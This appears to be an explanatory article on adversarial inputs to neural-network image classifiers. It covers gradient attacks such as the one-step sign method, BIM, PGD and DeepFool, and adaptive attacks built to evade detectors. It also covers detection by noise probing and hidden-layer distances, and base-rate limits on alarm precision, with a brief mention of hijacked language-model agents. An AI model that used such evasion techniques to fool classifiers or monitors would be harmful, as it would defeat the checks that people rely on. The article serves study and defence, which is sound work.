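# How neural networks respond differently to adversarial and clean inputs, and why people struggle to read the difference

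## Adversarial inputs, confidence and detection: what the reader needs to know

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog". Its behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program labels most of a collection of examples correctly. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered or composed to make the network give a wrong or unwanted output. In the best-known cases, someone changes a photograph so slightly that a person sees the same picture as before, but the network gives it a different label, often with high confidence. The change is called a perturbation. A clean input is one that nobody has altered to mislead the network.

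Researchers have looked for ways to detect adversarial inputs for more than a decade. Many of their methods examine the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer rather than the picture itself, because a change too small to see can still alter those numbers measurably. People tend to find the numbers as hard to read as the change to the picture.

### From pixels to a label

A computer represents a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer of a network computes many weighted sums of these numbers and passes each sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Each result is the activation of one unit, and the activations of a layer together form a vector. The next layer performs the same kind of calculation on that vector, and so on through the network. A three-layer network can be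 written as φ(x) = φ₃(φ₂(φ₁(x))), where x is the image and φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are the layers.

The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a network has three classes, cat, dog and fox, and produces logits of 4, 2 and 1 for a photograph of a cat. The powers are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The label is "cat", and the network's confidence, the probability of the class it selects, is 0.84.

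Now suppose an invisible perturbation moves the logits to 2.5, 4.5 and 1. The same arithmetic gives "dog" a probability of 0.86, so confidence in this wrong answer is slightly higher than it was in the right one.

Softmax probabilities must add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, and no step in the calculation checks whether the picture resembles anything in the training data. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 14, 12 and 11 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1. The logits therefore contain information that the confidence doesn't, which is one reason people who build detectors prefer to use values computed before softmax.

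### What counts as adversarial, and how gradients find it

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a survey of detection methods, give the usual formal definition. Write f(x) for the label of a clean input x. An input x′ is adversarial if it satisfies two conditions:

- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: the distance between x′ and x is at most a small number ε;
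- f(x′) ≠ f(x): the label changes.

The distance may be the largest change to any single number in the image, or the straight-line distance calculated from the changes to all the numbers. Either measure is used as a substitute for a human judgement that the two pictures look alike.

The formal limit on how much an input may change is imperfect, and real attackers have no reason to respect it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, calls it a misconception that adversarial inputs should be minimally perturbed, because an attacker who may change an input by a certain amount will use all of it to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Some attackers don't use mathematics at all. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an analysis that found 100 adversarial pages among 4,600 web pages a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain.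 Their makers had used cropping, masking and blurring. The formal definition also fits text badly, because text changes in whole characters and words. A prompt written to mislead a language model is therefore adversarial only in the wider sense of an input composed for that purpose.

Finding an x′ close to x by trial and error would take far too long, so attackers use the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast an output of the network would rise or fall if that pixel became a little brighter. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the weights, but an attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reduced the procedure to one step, which computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases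 the error. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, this made one network mislabel 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Stronger attacks take many small steps and pull the image back to the permitted distance whenever it moves further than ε from the original.

Computing a network's gradient requires access to its weights, but an attacker without access can often fool it with adversarial inputs made using a network of their own. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained networks on separate halves of MNIST. They made adversarial digits for a network trained on one half and enlarged the perturbations somewhat. A network trained on the other half mislabelled 43% of these digits, compared with 2.7% of digits with random noise of the same size.

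The paper by Szegedy and colleagues that gave adversarial examples their name circulated in December 2013, though most later work cites it by its publication year, 2014. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) had independently found the gradient method in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013, although the open online copy is from 2017. Biggio and Roli trace the older idea of fooling a classifier to 2004 work on spam filters, where a few well-chosen words could get a message through. They also report that the two 2013 groups had different aims. Biggio's group worked in computer security and wanted to know how malware might evade a detector. Szegedy's group wanted to understand what a network had learned, so they searched for the smallest change that would alter its answer. They expected to see the object or the background visibly transformed, but the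 changes were almost invisible, so this attempt to read the network failed.

### Why the inside must differ, and why that may not be enough

When a clean image and its altered copy get different labels, their activations must normally differ at every layer, because a trained network in use is normally a fixed calculation: each layer returns the same output whenever it gets the same input. If the two images produced identical activations at some layer, every later layer would match too, and so would the logits and the label. The difference is tiny at the pixels, but by the end it must be large enough to change which logit is largest. In the example above, the cat logit's lead over the dog logit went from +2 to −2.

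Goodfellow and colleagues explain how a small difference between inputs can grow so fast. If a unit computes a weighted sum of all 150,528 numbers in an image, with weights of average size 0.01, an attacker can shift each number by 0.007 in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum then rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5, whereas random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.03. No pixel has changed noticeably. Many layers can compound the attacker's effect. Szegedy and colleagues calculated, for each main layer of the image classifier AlexNet, an upper limit on how much the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The limits run from 2.75 to 11, and the eight multiply to roughly 790,000. Szegedy and colleagues stress that large upper limits do not prove that adversarial inputs exist, though small enough ones would rule them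 out.

So an adversarial image always produces different activations from its clean original, but this doesn't guarantee that a detector can catch it. A detector in use never has the original for comparison. It can only test whether the image's activations look like those of clean images in general. If the network labels an altered image of a cat "dog", its activations must differ from those for the unaltered image, but they could be just like those for an ordinary image of a dog.

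Biggio and Roli describe an attack on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that recognises 28 kinds of household object from activations near the end of a deep network. One defence rejected any image whose activations lay far from those of known objects. It worked against small perturbations but failed against larger ones, because the activations of the altered images became indistinguishable from those of the class the attacker was aiming for, even though the images still looked nothing like that object. Researchers therefore have to test how often activations separate adversarial inputs from clean ones, and the result can depend on the size of the perturbation.

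### How to score a detector

A detector is a rule or a second model that labels an input as clean or adversarial. Most detectors compute a score and flag every input whose score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other. Researchers usually fix the false positive rate first. *PASA* (2024), a paper on a detector of the same name, sets thresholds for false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, then measures the rate again on new images because it will probably differ on them.

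Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under the curve is the chance that the detector gives a randomly drawn adversarial input a higher score than a randomly drawn clean one. Suppose two adversarial inputs score 0.9 and 0.6, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The adversarial input has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, while a detector that scores every adversarial input above every clean one has an AUROC of 1.

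All these figures apply to the attacks tested, and the detectors may do far worse against others. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and tries to evade it, for instance by searching for an image that changes the label while keeping the detector's score low. Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish attackers with no knowledge of the detector, with limited knowledge (such as its type but not its training data) and with perfect knowledge. They also cite an experiment in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues broke all ten detectors they examined by designing the attacks around them.

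A weak attack can make a classifier seem more robust than it is, as a case from malware research shows. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files with the most aggressive method they could think of. The attack succeeded for 0.025% of the files, and they concluded that nonlinear classifiers were surprisingly robust. But the attack was in effect one for linear classifiers. After Biggio's group developed the gradient method for attacking nonlinear ones, Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that such detectors were vulnerable.

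### When attacks are rare

A reviewer who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be genuine. This probability is the precision, the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial. Neither the true positive rate nor the AUROC measures it.

Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, and that a detector catches 95% of these at a false positive rate of 5%. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are adversarial and the detector flags 950 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 clean inputs, which is 49,950. That makes about 53 clean inputs for each real attack, and fewer than 2% of the cases on the reviewer's desk are genuine. With the same share of attacks, a false positive rate of 1% would bring the precision to about 9%, and one of 0.1% to about 49%. The general formula, with π for the share of attacks, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, is:

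precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Stefan Axelsson brought this arithmetic to computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false alarm rate is what limits systems that watch networks for intruders. The journal version, Axelsson (2000), uses a medical example. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test for it is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson adds that the result often surprises people, himself included. The error is to neglect the base rate, which here is how common the disease is.

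AUROC measures how well a detector separates adversarial inputs from clean ones, but it takes no account of how common each is, so it cannot show what share of alarms will be false. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured the effect of attack frequency on detectors for language-model agents. These agents carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients, and hidden instructions can hijack them. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, yet it raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one when 2% of sessions were attacks. If 1 session in 1,000 were an attack, the same false-alarm and miss rates would mean that only about 0.4% of its alarms were true. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and only one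 evaluation included adaptive attackers.

The precision a detector needs depends on the consequences of an alarm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that a telephone call to confirm a large bank transfer can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would. It also recommends reporting precision across a range of plausible base rates, since the true rate is rarely known. The rate of 1 in 1,000 used above, for example, is an assumption. In the phishing case, about 2% of the pages were adversarial, but the sample included only pages that the system had already singled out as doubtful.

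### What a person may fail to read

People can go wrong in three separate places here, and it is easy to run them together.

People may not notice that someone has altered an input, and how easily they can read it is a poor guide to whether a network will misclassify it. Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits with so much random noise that people could hardly read them, but a network still labelled half correctly. It mislabelled every adversarial digit, even though those were easy to read.

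People may fail to see why a model chose its label even when nothing is hidden. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one of the simplest kinds of classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on adversarial ones. The model is so simple that one can print its worst possible perturbation as a picture, yet a human observer would not readily recognise that the picture has anything to do with 3s and 7s. Larger networks are harder to interpret because they may rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. They may also store more features than they have dimensions, which is known as superposition.

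They may also misread a detector's score. A reviewer who knows that a detector catches 95% of attacks can easily assume that an alarm has a 95% chance of being a real attack, when in the example above the chance is less than 2%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists neglect of the base rate as a common pitfall in the field and recommends that researchers discuss false positives in a way that shows readers the workload they create.

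Experiments test these failures separately. In some, people judge whether an image has been tampered with. In others, they guess the label a network gave it, or decide how to act on an alarm. Someone may do well at one task and badly at the rest. A radiologist could spot an altered scan without knowing why the network misread it, and an engineer could trace the error through every layer and still trust the alarm too much.

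## An image classifier's scores when noise is added

Distrusting a classifier's low-confidence labels catches some adversarial images but misses others, because the confidence depends on how the attacker made the image. Adding random noise to the image and measuring how the logits change often gives a more reliable signal.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions with different labels. The border between two regions is the decision boundary, where the two highest logits are equal. DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that will give an image another label, stops just past the boundary, so the wrong class's logit is only slightly higher than the next highest. The basic iterative method (BIM), a many-step gradient attack, can continue after the label has changed, which makes this gap much larger.

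*Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (Aigrain and Detyniecki, 2019) reports an average confidence of 54.0% for DeepFool images and 94.8% for correctly labelled clean ones. A simple confidence threshold separates these two groups well but fails badly on BIM images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, using confidence to distinguish BIM images from clean ones gave an AUROC of only 0.144, where 0.5 is chance. In about 86% of pairs of one BIM image and one clean image, the BIM image had the higher confidence.

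Aigrain and Detyniecki also trained a small three-layer network to predict from the logits whether a label was correct. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for both methods.

| Images to separate from correctly labelled clean ones | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of the logit detector |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.144 | 0.979 |
| One-step gradient attack | 0.895 | 0.944 |
| DeepFool | 0.950 | 0.890 |
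| Ordinary errors | 0.676 | 0.698 |

Logits help distinguish adversarial from clean inputs because softmax discards their overall level. On MNIST, the highest logit averaged 16.5 for clean digits, 10.8 for those altered by the BIM attack and 3.4 for those altered by DeepFool. Aigrain and Detyniecki suggest that an attack can increase the wrong class's probability more easily by lowering the other logits than by raising that class's logit. They trained and tested their detector on the same types of attack, so its results don't show how well it would detect an unfamiliar one. On DeepFool images, it did worse than simply using the classifier's confidence.

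Attacks that make slight perturbations and attacks that make larger ones differ in the same way on larger photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured confidence as the margin between the highest and second-highest logits, and plotted it for 500 clean images and for images from several attacks. Two attacks that make very slight perturbations left unusually small margins, while projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of BIM that makes larger perturbations, produced large ones. Their detector therefore has two parts, one that examines the pixels and one that examines a gradient derived from the confidence. The gradient part alone reached 91.1% accuracy on one of the slight attacks, but only 68.5% on the Carlini-Wagner attack, which also searches for small perturbations. The pixel part alone reached 76.2% and 92.2%,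 respectively. A small network that received only the logits reached 75.8% and 60.6%, so the strong results with logits on ten-class data do not necessarily carry over to ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

An attacker can also aim for high confidence. In *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) added detector networks that take a classifier's last three layers as input, and flagged an image when the final detector network's confidence was low. They set the thresholds to reject at most 10% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, this check flagged 86% of DeepFool images but only 36% of images from a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack tuned for high confidence. The classifier still labelled about a quarter of those Carlini-Wagner images correctly, so some of the misses were harmless. On MNIST, the check flagged 99% of images from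 the same attack, which suggests that the attack's success depends heavily on the data.

### Noise as a probe

Defenders had already tried adding noise to an image before classifying it, hoping to mask any adversarial perturbation and restore the right label. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, argue that noise alone rarely does this without reducing accuracy on clean images too much. They instead measure how the classifier's scores change when noise is added, which can reveal an attack even if the label stays the same.

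Write y for the class the network predicts for an image x, z for any rival class, f_y and f_z for their logits, and η for the noise. The test has three steps:

1. Compute how far the noise shifts the gap between the two logits: g_z = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)]. A positive value means that the rival has gained on the predicted class.
2. Average g_z over many draws of noise and standardise it: s_z = (average g_z − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same shift for clean training images of class y.
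3. Flag the image if s_z reaches a threshold τ for at least one rival z.

Each pair of classes has its own μ, σ and τ, because noise narrows the gap between scores more for some pairs than for others. Adding noise to a clean photograph of a dog, for example, may narrow the gap between "dog" and "fox" more than the gap between "dog" and "truck".

The altered cat image from the earlier example has logits of 2.5 for cat, 4.5 for dog and 1 for fox. With noise, the logits average 3.2, 3.7 and 1 (these numbers and those below are invented too). Cat minus dog rises from −2.0 to −0.5, a shift of 1.5. For clean images of dogs, this shift averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the score for cat is (1.5 − 0.1) / 0.3, or about 4.7. Fox minus dog rises by 0.8, but for clean images of dogs that shift averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the score for fox is only 1.2. With a threshold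 of 3 for both pairs, the test flags the image because of the cat score, even though dog still has the highest logit.

One can't use the normal distribution to convert the 4.7 into a probability, because σ describes single noisy copies and the score is an average over many. Roth and colleagues instead used held-out clean and attacked images to choose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while flagging fewer than 1% of clean images. They used several kinds and strengths of noise, with 256 noisy copies for each combination, and took a majority vote. Running all those copies through the network is slow, but they saw no large loss from using fewer copies and only the best combination.

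They attacked the images with PGD, using the smallest perturbation limit at which nearly all attacks succeeded, which was 8/255 of the brightness range for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet. Across three CIFAR-10 networks, the test flagged between 93.8% and 99.1% of attacked images and between 0.2% and 1.4% of clean ones. Across five ImageNet networks, it flagged at least 99.6% of attacked images and at most 1.9% of clean ones. But if 1 image in 1,000 were adversarial, only about 11% of the images flagged for one of the ImageNet networks would be adversarial.

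### Why noise favours the original class

The signal has to come from the network's curvature. If each logit were just a weighted sum of the pixels, noise with an average of zero would leave the gap between logits unchanged on average, for both clean and adversarial images.

Roth and colleagues used a version of DeepFool to measure the shortest distance from each image to a decision boundary. The distance averaged 0.37 for their adversarial images and 0.27 for the clean ones. The adversarial images were slightly further away on average, which counts against the obvious explanation that their scores respond differently to noise because they lie closer to a boundary.

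They propose instead that an adversarial image sits inside a narrow cone that reaches into the original class's territory. For one attacked image, they followed the attack's direction to ten times the original distance, and the probability of the original class stayed low. But when they averaged over random directions perpendicular to the attack, they found that the original class surrounded the adversarial image. Random noise in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any one direction, so it moves the image sideways, towards its original class. That class is also the natural one to return to, because on CIFAR-10 an adversarial image lay less than a tenth as far from its original as from any other image in the dataset.

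Adding noise to an adversarial image usually doesn't raise the original class's score enough to restore the original label. As Roth and colleagues increased the noise, the original class gained probability faster than the strongest other class, but it never became the most probable. Someone who watched only the label would miss this gain.

If the cone explanation is right, the noise test should also detect adversarial images that the network classifies with high confidence, because the width of the region matters more than how far the wrong class's score leads. The evidence mostly supports this. PGD attacks make confidence misleading, yet the test caught nearly all PGD images, and the rate hardly changed between 10 and 1,000 attack steps. Weaker perturbations were harder to detect. The test caught 91.6% of Carlini-Wagner images with 4.8% false positives, somewhat worse than on PGD. Feature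 squeezing, which compares the network's output before and after simplifying the image, did better on Carlini-Wagner images (100%) than on PGD images (55%), according to figures that Roth and colleagues quote.

An attack that searches for a wide region of the wrong class is a harder case than high confidence, because noise has little effect there and the test depends on that effect. Detection fell to between 71% and 81% when Roth and colleagues tried an attack that took their noise into account, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) cites later work that exposed flaws in the test under such attacks.

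### Attacking the image a second time

A defender who owns the network can compute a better perturbation than random noise. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) start with an image that a detector has already flagged. They perturb it again, lowering the network's confidence in its current label until the label changes, and take the new label as the one the image had before the attack.

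The method relies on the attacker having searched for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Such a perturbation leaves the image just past the decision boundary, so a tiny second perturbation takes it back. For CIFAR-10 images altered by BIM, the original perturbation had an average length of 0.270, while the second needed a length of about 0.0008. When the attacker wanted any wrong label, Morimoto and colleagues recovered the correct one in more than 91% of cases for each of the seven attacks they tried, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

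Results were much worse when the attacker used the one-step gradient attack to target a particular wrong label. On CIFAR-10, the method recovered 96% of images if the target was the network's second-ranked label, 27% if it was the third and 12% if it was the fifth. Reaching an unlikely label in one straight step takes a large perturbation, and the region of a third class may lie between the adversarial image and its original class. Attacks that took many small steps produced smaller perturbations, and the method still recovered about 85% of BIM images aimed at the fifth-ranked label.

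Morimoto and colleagues also added random noise to 25 copies of each image and took a majority vote of the classifier's labels. At the best noise level, the vote restored the original label for about 99% of BIM images on MNIST and ImageNet, and for 80% on CIFAR-10. Near a flat boundary, noise should carry an image back only about half the time, so they conclude that the original class surrounds such images on most sides. This agrees with the cone proposed seven years earlier. The vote did poorly on an attack that changes a few pixels heavily, restoring the label for at most 42% of images.

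A method called Attack as Defense detects adversarial images by how easily a second attack changes their labels. It counts the steps the attack needs and flags images that need too few. Morimoto and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, where one version caught an average of 99.3% of adversarial images from four attacks but also flagged 12.4% of clean images.

This detector assumes that adversarial images lie unusually close to a boundary, but Roth and colleagues found that their adversarial images were slightly further away than clean ones. The difference probably comes from the attacks, since PGD used all the perturbation it was allowed, while many of the images in the 2026 experiments had barely crossed the boundary. Each test can catch images that the other would miss, because counting steps measures distance to the boundary and the noise test measures which class's score rises.

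### Other ways to disturb an image

Noise is only one way to disturb an image. In an experiment in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025), covering parts of adversarial images made their labels unstable and considerably lowered the classifier's confidence. The paper proposes using this effect for detection. The detector in *AEGIS* (2026) flips the image, blurs it, changes its brightness or compresses it, then computes five measures of instability, including the share of altered copies whose label disagrees with the majority.

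Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) use a very simple version of the noise test in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*. Their networks classify chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina as healthy or diseased, so there is only one rival class. The test adds a little Gaussian noise to an image and flags it if the output moves by more than two standard deviations of the shift for clean images. Across four attacks, three networks and three data sets, it caught an average of 94.8% of attacked images, with 3.0% false positives. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for the one-step attack on one of the retina classifiers. The averages are for the noise level that worked best, so a hospital that had to choose a level in advance might get worse results.

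### What a reviewer would miss

A reviewer who sees only "dog, 0.86" cannot tell whether the image is the altered cat or a real photograph of a dog. If the reviewer checks only labels with low scores, they will inspect most DeepFool images but miss most BIM images. Many of the low-scoring cases will also be ordinary classifier mistakes, not attacks.

The reviewer would also miss the most useful clue to the right answer, the rival class that gains when noise is added. Roth and colleagues trained a simple second classifier on the noise scores to choose a corrected label. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, it raised the accuracy of their best network from 2.6% to 92.7%, and accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.2 percentage points. In the invented example, the reviewer could use the scores of 4.7 for cat and 1.2 for fox to decide which alternative to look for in the picture.

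Even with those scores, the reviewer couldn't be sure that anyone had attacked the image. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector that combines several deepfake classifiers' reactions to small changes in an image, and that separated adversarial images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.98. But when the researchers re-encoded real photographs as moderate-quality JPEGs, the pattern of instability became indistinguishable from that of an attack. They tested only twenty photographs this way, but many websites and messaging services re-encode every picture that people upload.

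## Distances inside the hidden layers of an image classifier

Most of the tests in the previous section use a classifier's final scores. A detector can also examine the earlier layers. It records where the activations of clean images usually lie, then measures how far a new image's activations are from there. This can reveal an attack that a person reading the same activations would miss. How well it works depends on the attack, the choice of layers and often which attacks the detector's makers had examples of.

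### How the Mahalanobis detector works

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a departure as larger when it lies in a direction in which the data hardly vary. The detector works with a network that someone has already trained, and it leaves the network's weights alone. It has five steps:

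1. Run the clean training images through the network and record their activations at one layer. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of values, one for each position in the image, and the detector keeps only the average of each grid.
2. Compute the mean activation vector μ_c for each class c.
3. Compute one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes. It describes how much each activation varies around its class mean and which activations rise and fall together.
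4. Measure the squared distance from a new image's activations f(x) to each class mean, and keep the smallest: D(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).
5. Do the same at several layers and add up the distances, with a weight for each layer. Logistic regression, a simple method of fitting a yes-or-no classifier, sets the weights from examples of clean and attacked images.

Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the distance so that a high score means a normal image, but the calculation is otherwise the same.

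The detector also adjusts the image before taking the final measurement at each layer. It changes every pixel slightly in the direction that brings the activations closer to the nearest class mean, which is the one-step gradient attack in reverse. This helps separate normal images from abnormal ones. One test used a CIFAR-10 network and photographs of house numbers, which are unlike anything in its training data. At a threshold that rejected 5% of normal images, the plain distance at a single layer detected 54.5% of the house numbers. The adjustment raised this to 92.3%, and combining several layers as well raised it to 96.4%.

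Sharing one covariance matrix is a strong assumption, because it treats the activations of every class as a cloud of the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify it through a connection with softmax, which becomes visible when one expands the distance:

(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c) = fᵀΣ⁻¹f − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

If the clouds are Gaussian, meaning bell-shaped in every direction, the probability of each class depends only on how its distance compares with the others. The first term on the right is the same for every class, so it cancels, leaving a softmax of weighted sums, which is what the last layer of a classifier computes. So Gaussian clouds would suit a softmax classifier, but this doesn't prove that a trained network produces them. As a check, Lee and colleagues labelled test images by the nearest class mean, and the accuracy was about as high as with softmax.

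The term that cancels in softmax also helps explain what the distance adds. The distance keeps this term, which grows as the activations move away from the region where clean images lie, whatever the class.

### Why a person would not notice

Suppose that a layer has only two units, and that for clean images of one class their activations average (0, 0). The two vary independently, the first with a variance of 1 and the second with a variance of 0.01. A clean image has activations of (1.5, 0) and an adversarial image has activations of (0.5, 0.4). In ordinary distance, the adversarial image is much closer to the mean, at 0.64 compared with 1.5. The Mahalanobis distance divides each squared departure by the variance in that direction:

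- clean image: 1.5² / 1 + 0² / 0.01 = 2.25
- adversarial image: 0.5² / 1 + 0.4² / 0.01 = 0.25 + 16 = 16.25

The second unit moved by only 0.4, but its standard deviation is 0.1, so it moved by four standard deviations. If the clean activations are Gaussian, about one clean image in three scores above 2.25, and only about one in 3,400 scores above 16.25.

Someone who plotted the two units separately might still notice that 0.4 is a strange value for the second, but only because the direction in which clean images hardly vary happens to coincide with that unit. If the whole example is rotated by 45 degrees, each unit has a standard deviation of 0.71, and the two rise and fall almost together, with a correlation of 0.98. The adversarial activations become (0.07, 0.64), both within one standard deviation of the mean, while the clean activations become (1.06, 1.06), both about one and a half standard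 deviations away. A person who checked each unit against its normal range would pick the clean image as the odd one. The attack is visible in the difference between the two units, which is 0.57, about four times its standard deviation of 0.14. The Mahalanobis distances are still 2.25 and 16.25, because the covariance matrix rotates with the data.

The last hidden layer of one network in Lee and colleagues' experiments has 512 units, which make 130,816 pairs, and a combination that reveals an attack may involve many units at once. Plots of one activation at a time show little about these combinations. The paper on DeCLaW, another detector that uses hidden activations, reports that histograms of activations for clean and attacked images differ very little. A histogram shows how often each value occurs but not which values occur together, so it would hide the combination of values that reveals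 the attack in the rotated example.

The example makes detection look easier than it is because it has so few dimensions. In a layer with 512 independent Gaussian directions, a clean image's squared distance averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. An extra 16 from one direction would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. An attack stands out only if it disturbs many directions, or a few very strongly.

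### Attacks the detector has and hasn't seen

Lee and colleagues tested their detector with two networks, ResNet and DenseNet, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (the house numbers). They fitted the layer weights on a tenth of the test images and measured detection on the rest. The table shows the AUROC for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, first with weights fitted on the attack being tested, then with weights fitted only on the one-step gradient attack. LID, a rival detector, uses an image's nearest neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the data have around it.

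| Attack in the test | Mahalanobis, fitted on the same attack | Mahalanobis, fitted on the one-step attack | LID, fitted on the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| BIM | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.954 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.958 | 0.939 | 0.775 |
| DeepFool | 0.916 | 0.781 | 0.719 |

The Mahalanobis detector performs well on two of the three attacks it wasn't trained on, but its AUROC on DeepFool drops sharply. The drop is even larger for the ResNet trained on house numbers, from 0.957 to 0.722, yet for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 the AUROC is 0.834 whether or not the detector was trained on DeepFool. It would be hard to predict from results on one network how well a detector on another will perform against a new attack.

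The size of the perturbation doesn't explain why DeepFool images are hard to detect. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the largest change to any input number averaged 0.36 for DeepFool, 0.25 for the one-step attack and only 0.08 for Carlini-Wagner. Part of the reason may be that layer weights fitted on a different attack favour the wrong layers. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often separated DeepFool images from clean ones better than the final features did.

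An older detector in the same experiments did far worse on attacks it had not trained on. It combines the classifier's confidence with an estimate of how densely clean activations surround those of the image. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, its AUROC for BIM was 0.823 when it had trained on BIM, but 0.162 when it had trained on the one-step attack. The drop probably comes from its use of confidence, which in the experiments described earlier was usually low after the one-step attack and very high after BIM. A detector that has learned to treat low confidence as a sign of an attack will rate most BIM images as less likely to be adversarial than clean ones.

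An alarm from the Mahalanobis detector doesn't necessarily mean an attack, because unfamiliar images can also set it off, such as when a user uploads the wrong kind of picture. Lee and colleagues tuned one detector using only clean CIFAR-10 images and one-step attacks on them. At a threshold that rejected 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, it flagged 75.8% of unaltered photos of house numbers.

None of the four attacks took the detector into account, so the results don't show how it would do against an adaptive attacker.

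### How the change grows from layer to layer

The Mahalanobis detector measures each layer separately and only then combines the results. Other detectors look at how the layers relate to one another.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024) presents a method called Layer Regression. A small network, trained only on clean images, takes parts of the activation vectors from several early layers and predicts the activations of the last hidden layer. When someone attacks an image, the early activations stay close to those of the original, so the prediction changes little, but the actual activations of the last hidden layer change more. The detector flags the image if the prediction error exceeds a threshold, set at a chosen percentile of the errors on clean images.

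The early layers must be neither too early nor too late. From the very first layer, the last one is hard to predict even for clean images. From a layer near the end, prediction is easier, but the attack has already altered the activations on which the prediction depends. Mumcu and Yilmaz compared several choices on DeiT, a classifier built from attention layers, using CIFAR-100 images and two attacks:

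| Attention layers used for the prediction | AUROC for PGD | AUROC for PIF |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| Fifth, sixth and seventh | 0.867 | 0.972 |
| Eighth, thirteenth and seventeenth | 0.751 | 0.746 |
| Last | 0.567 | 0.521 |

The claim that the method needs only clean images is true of training the small network, but the comparison in which the fifth to seventh layers did best used attacked images.

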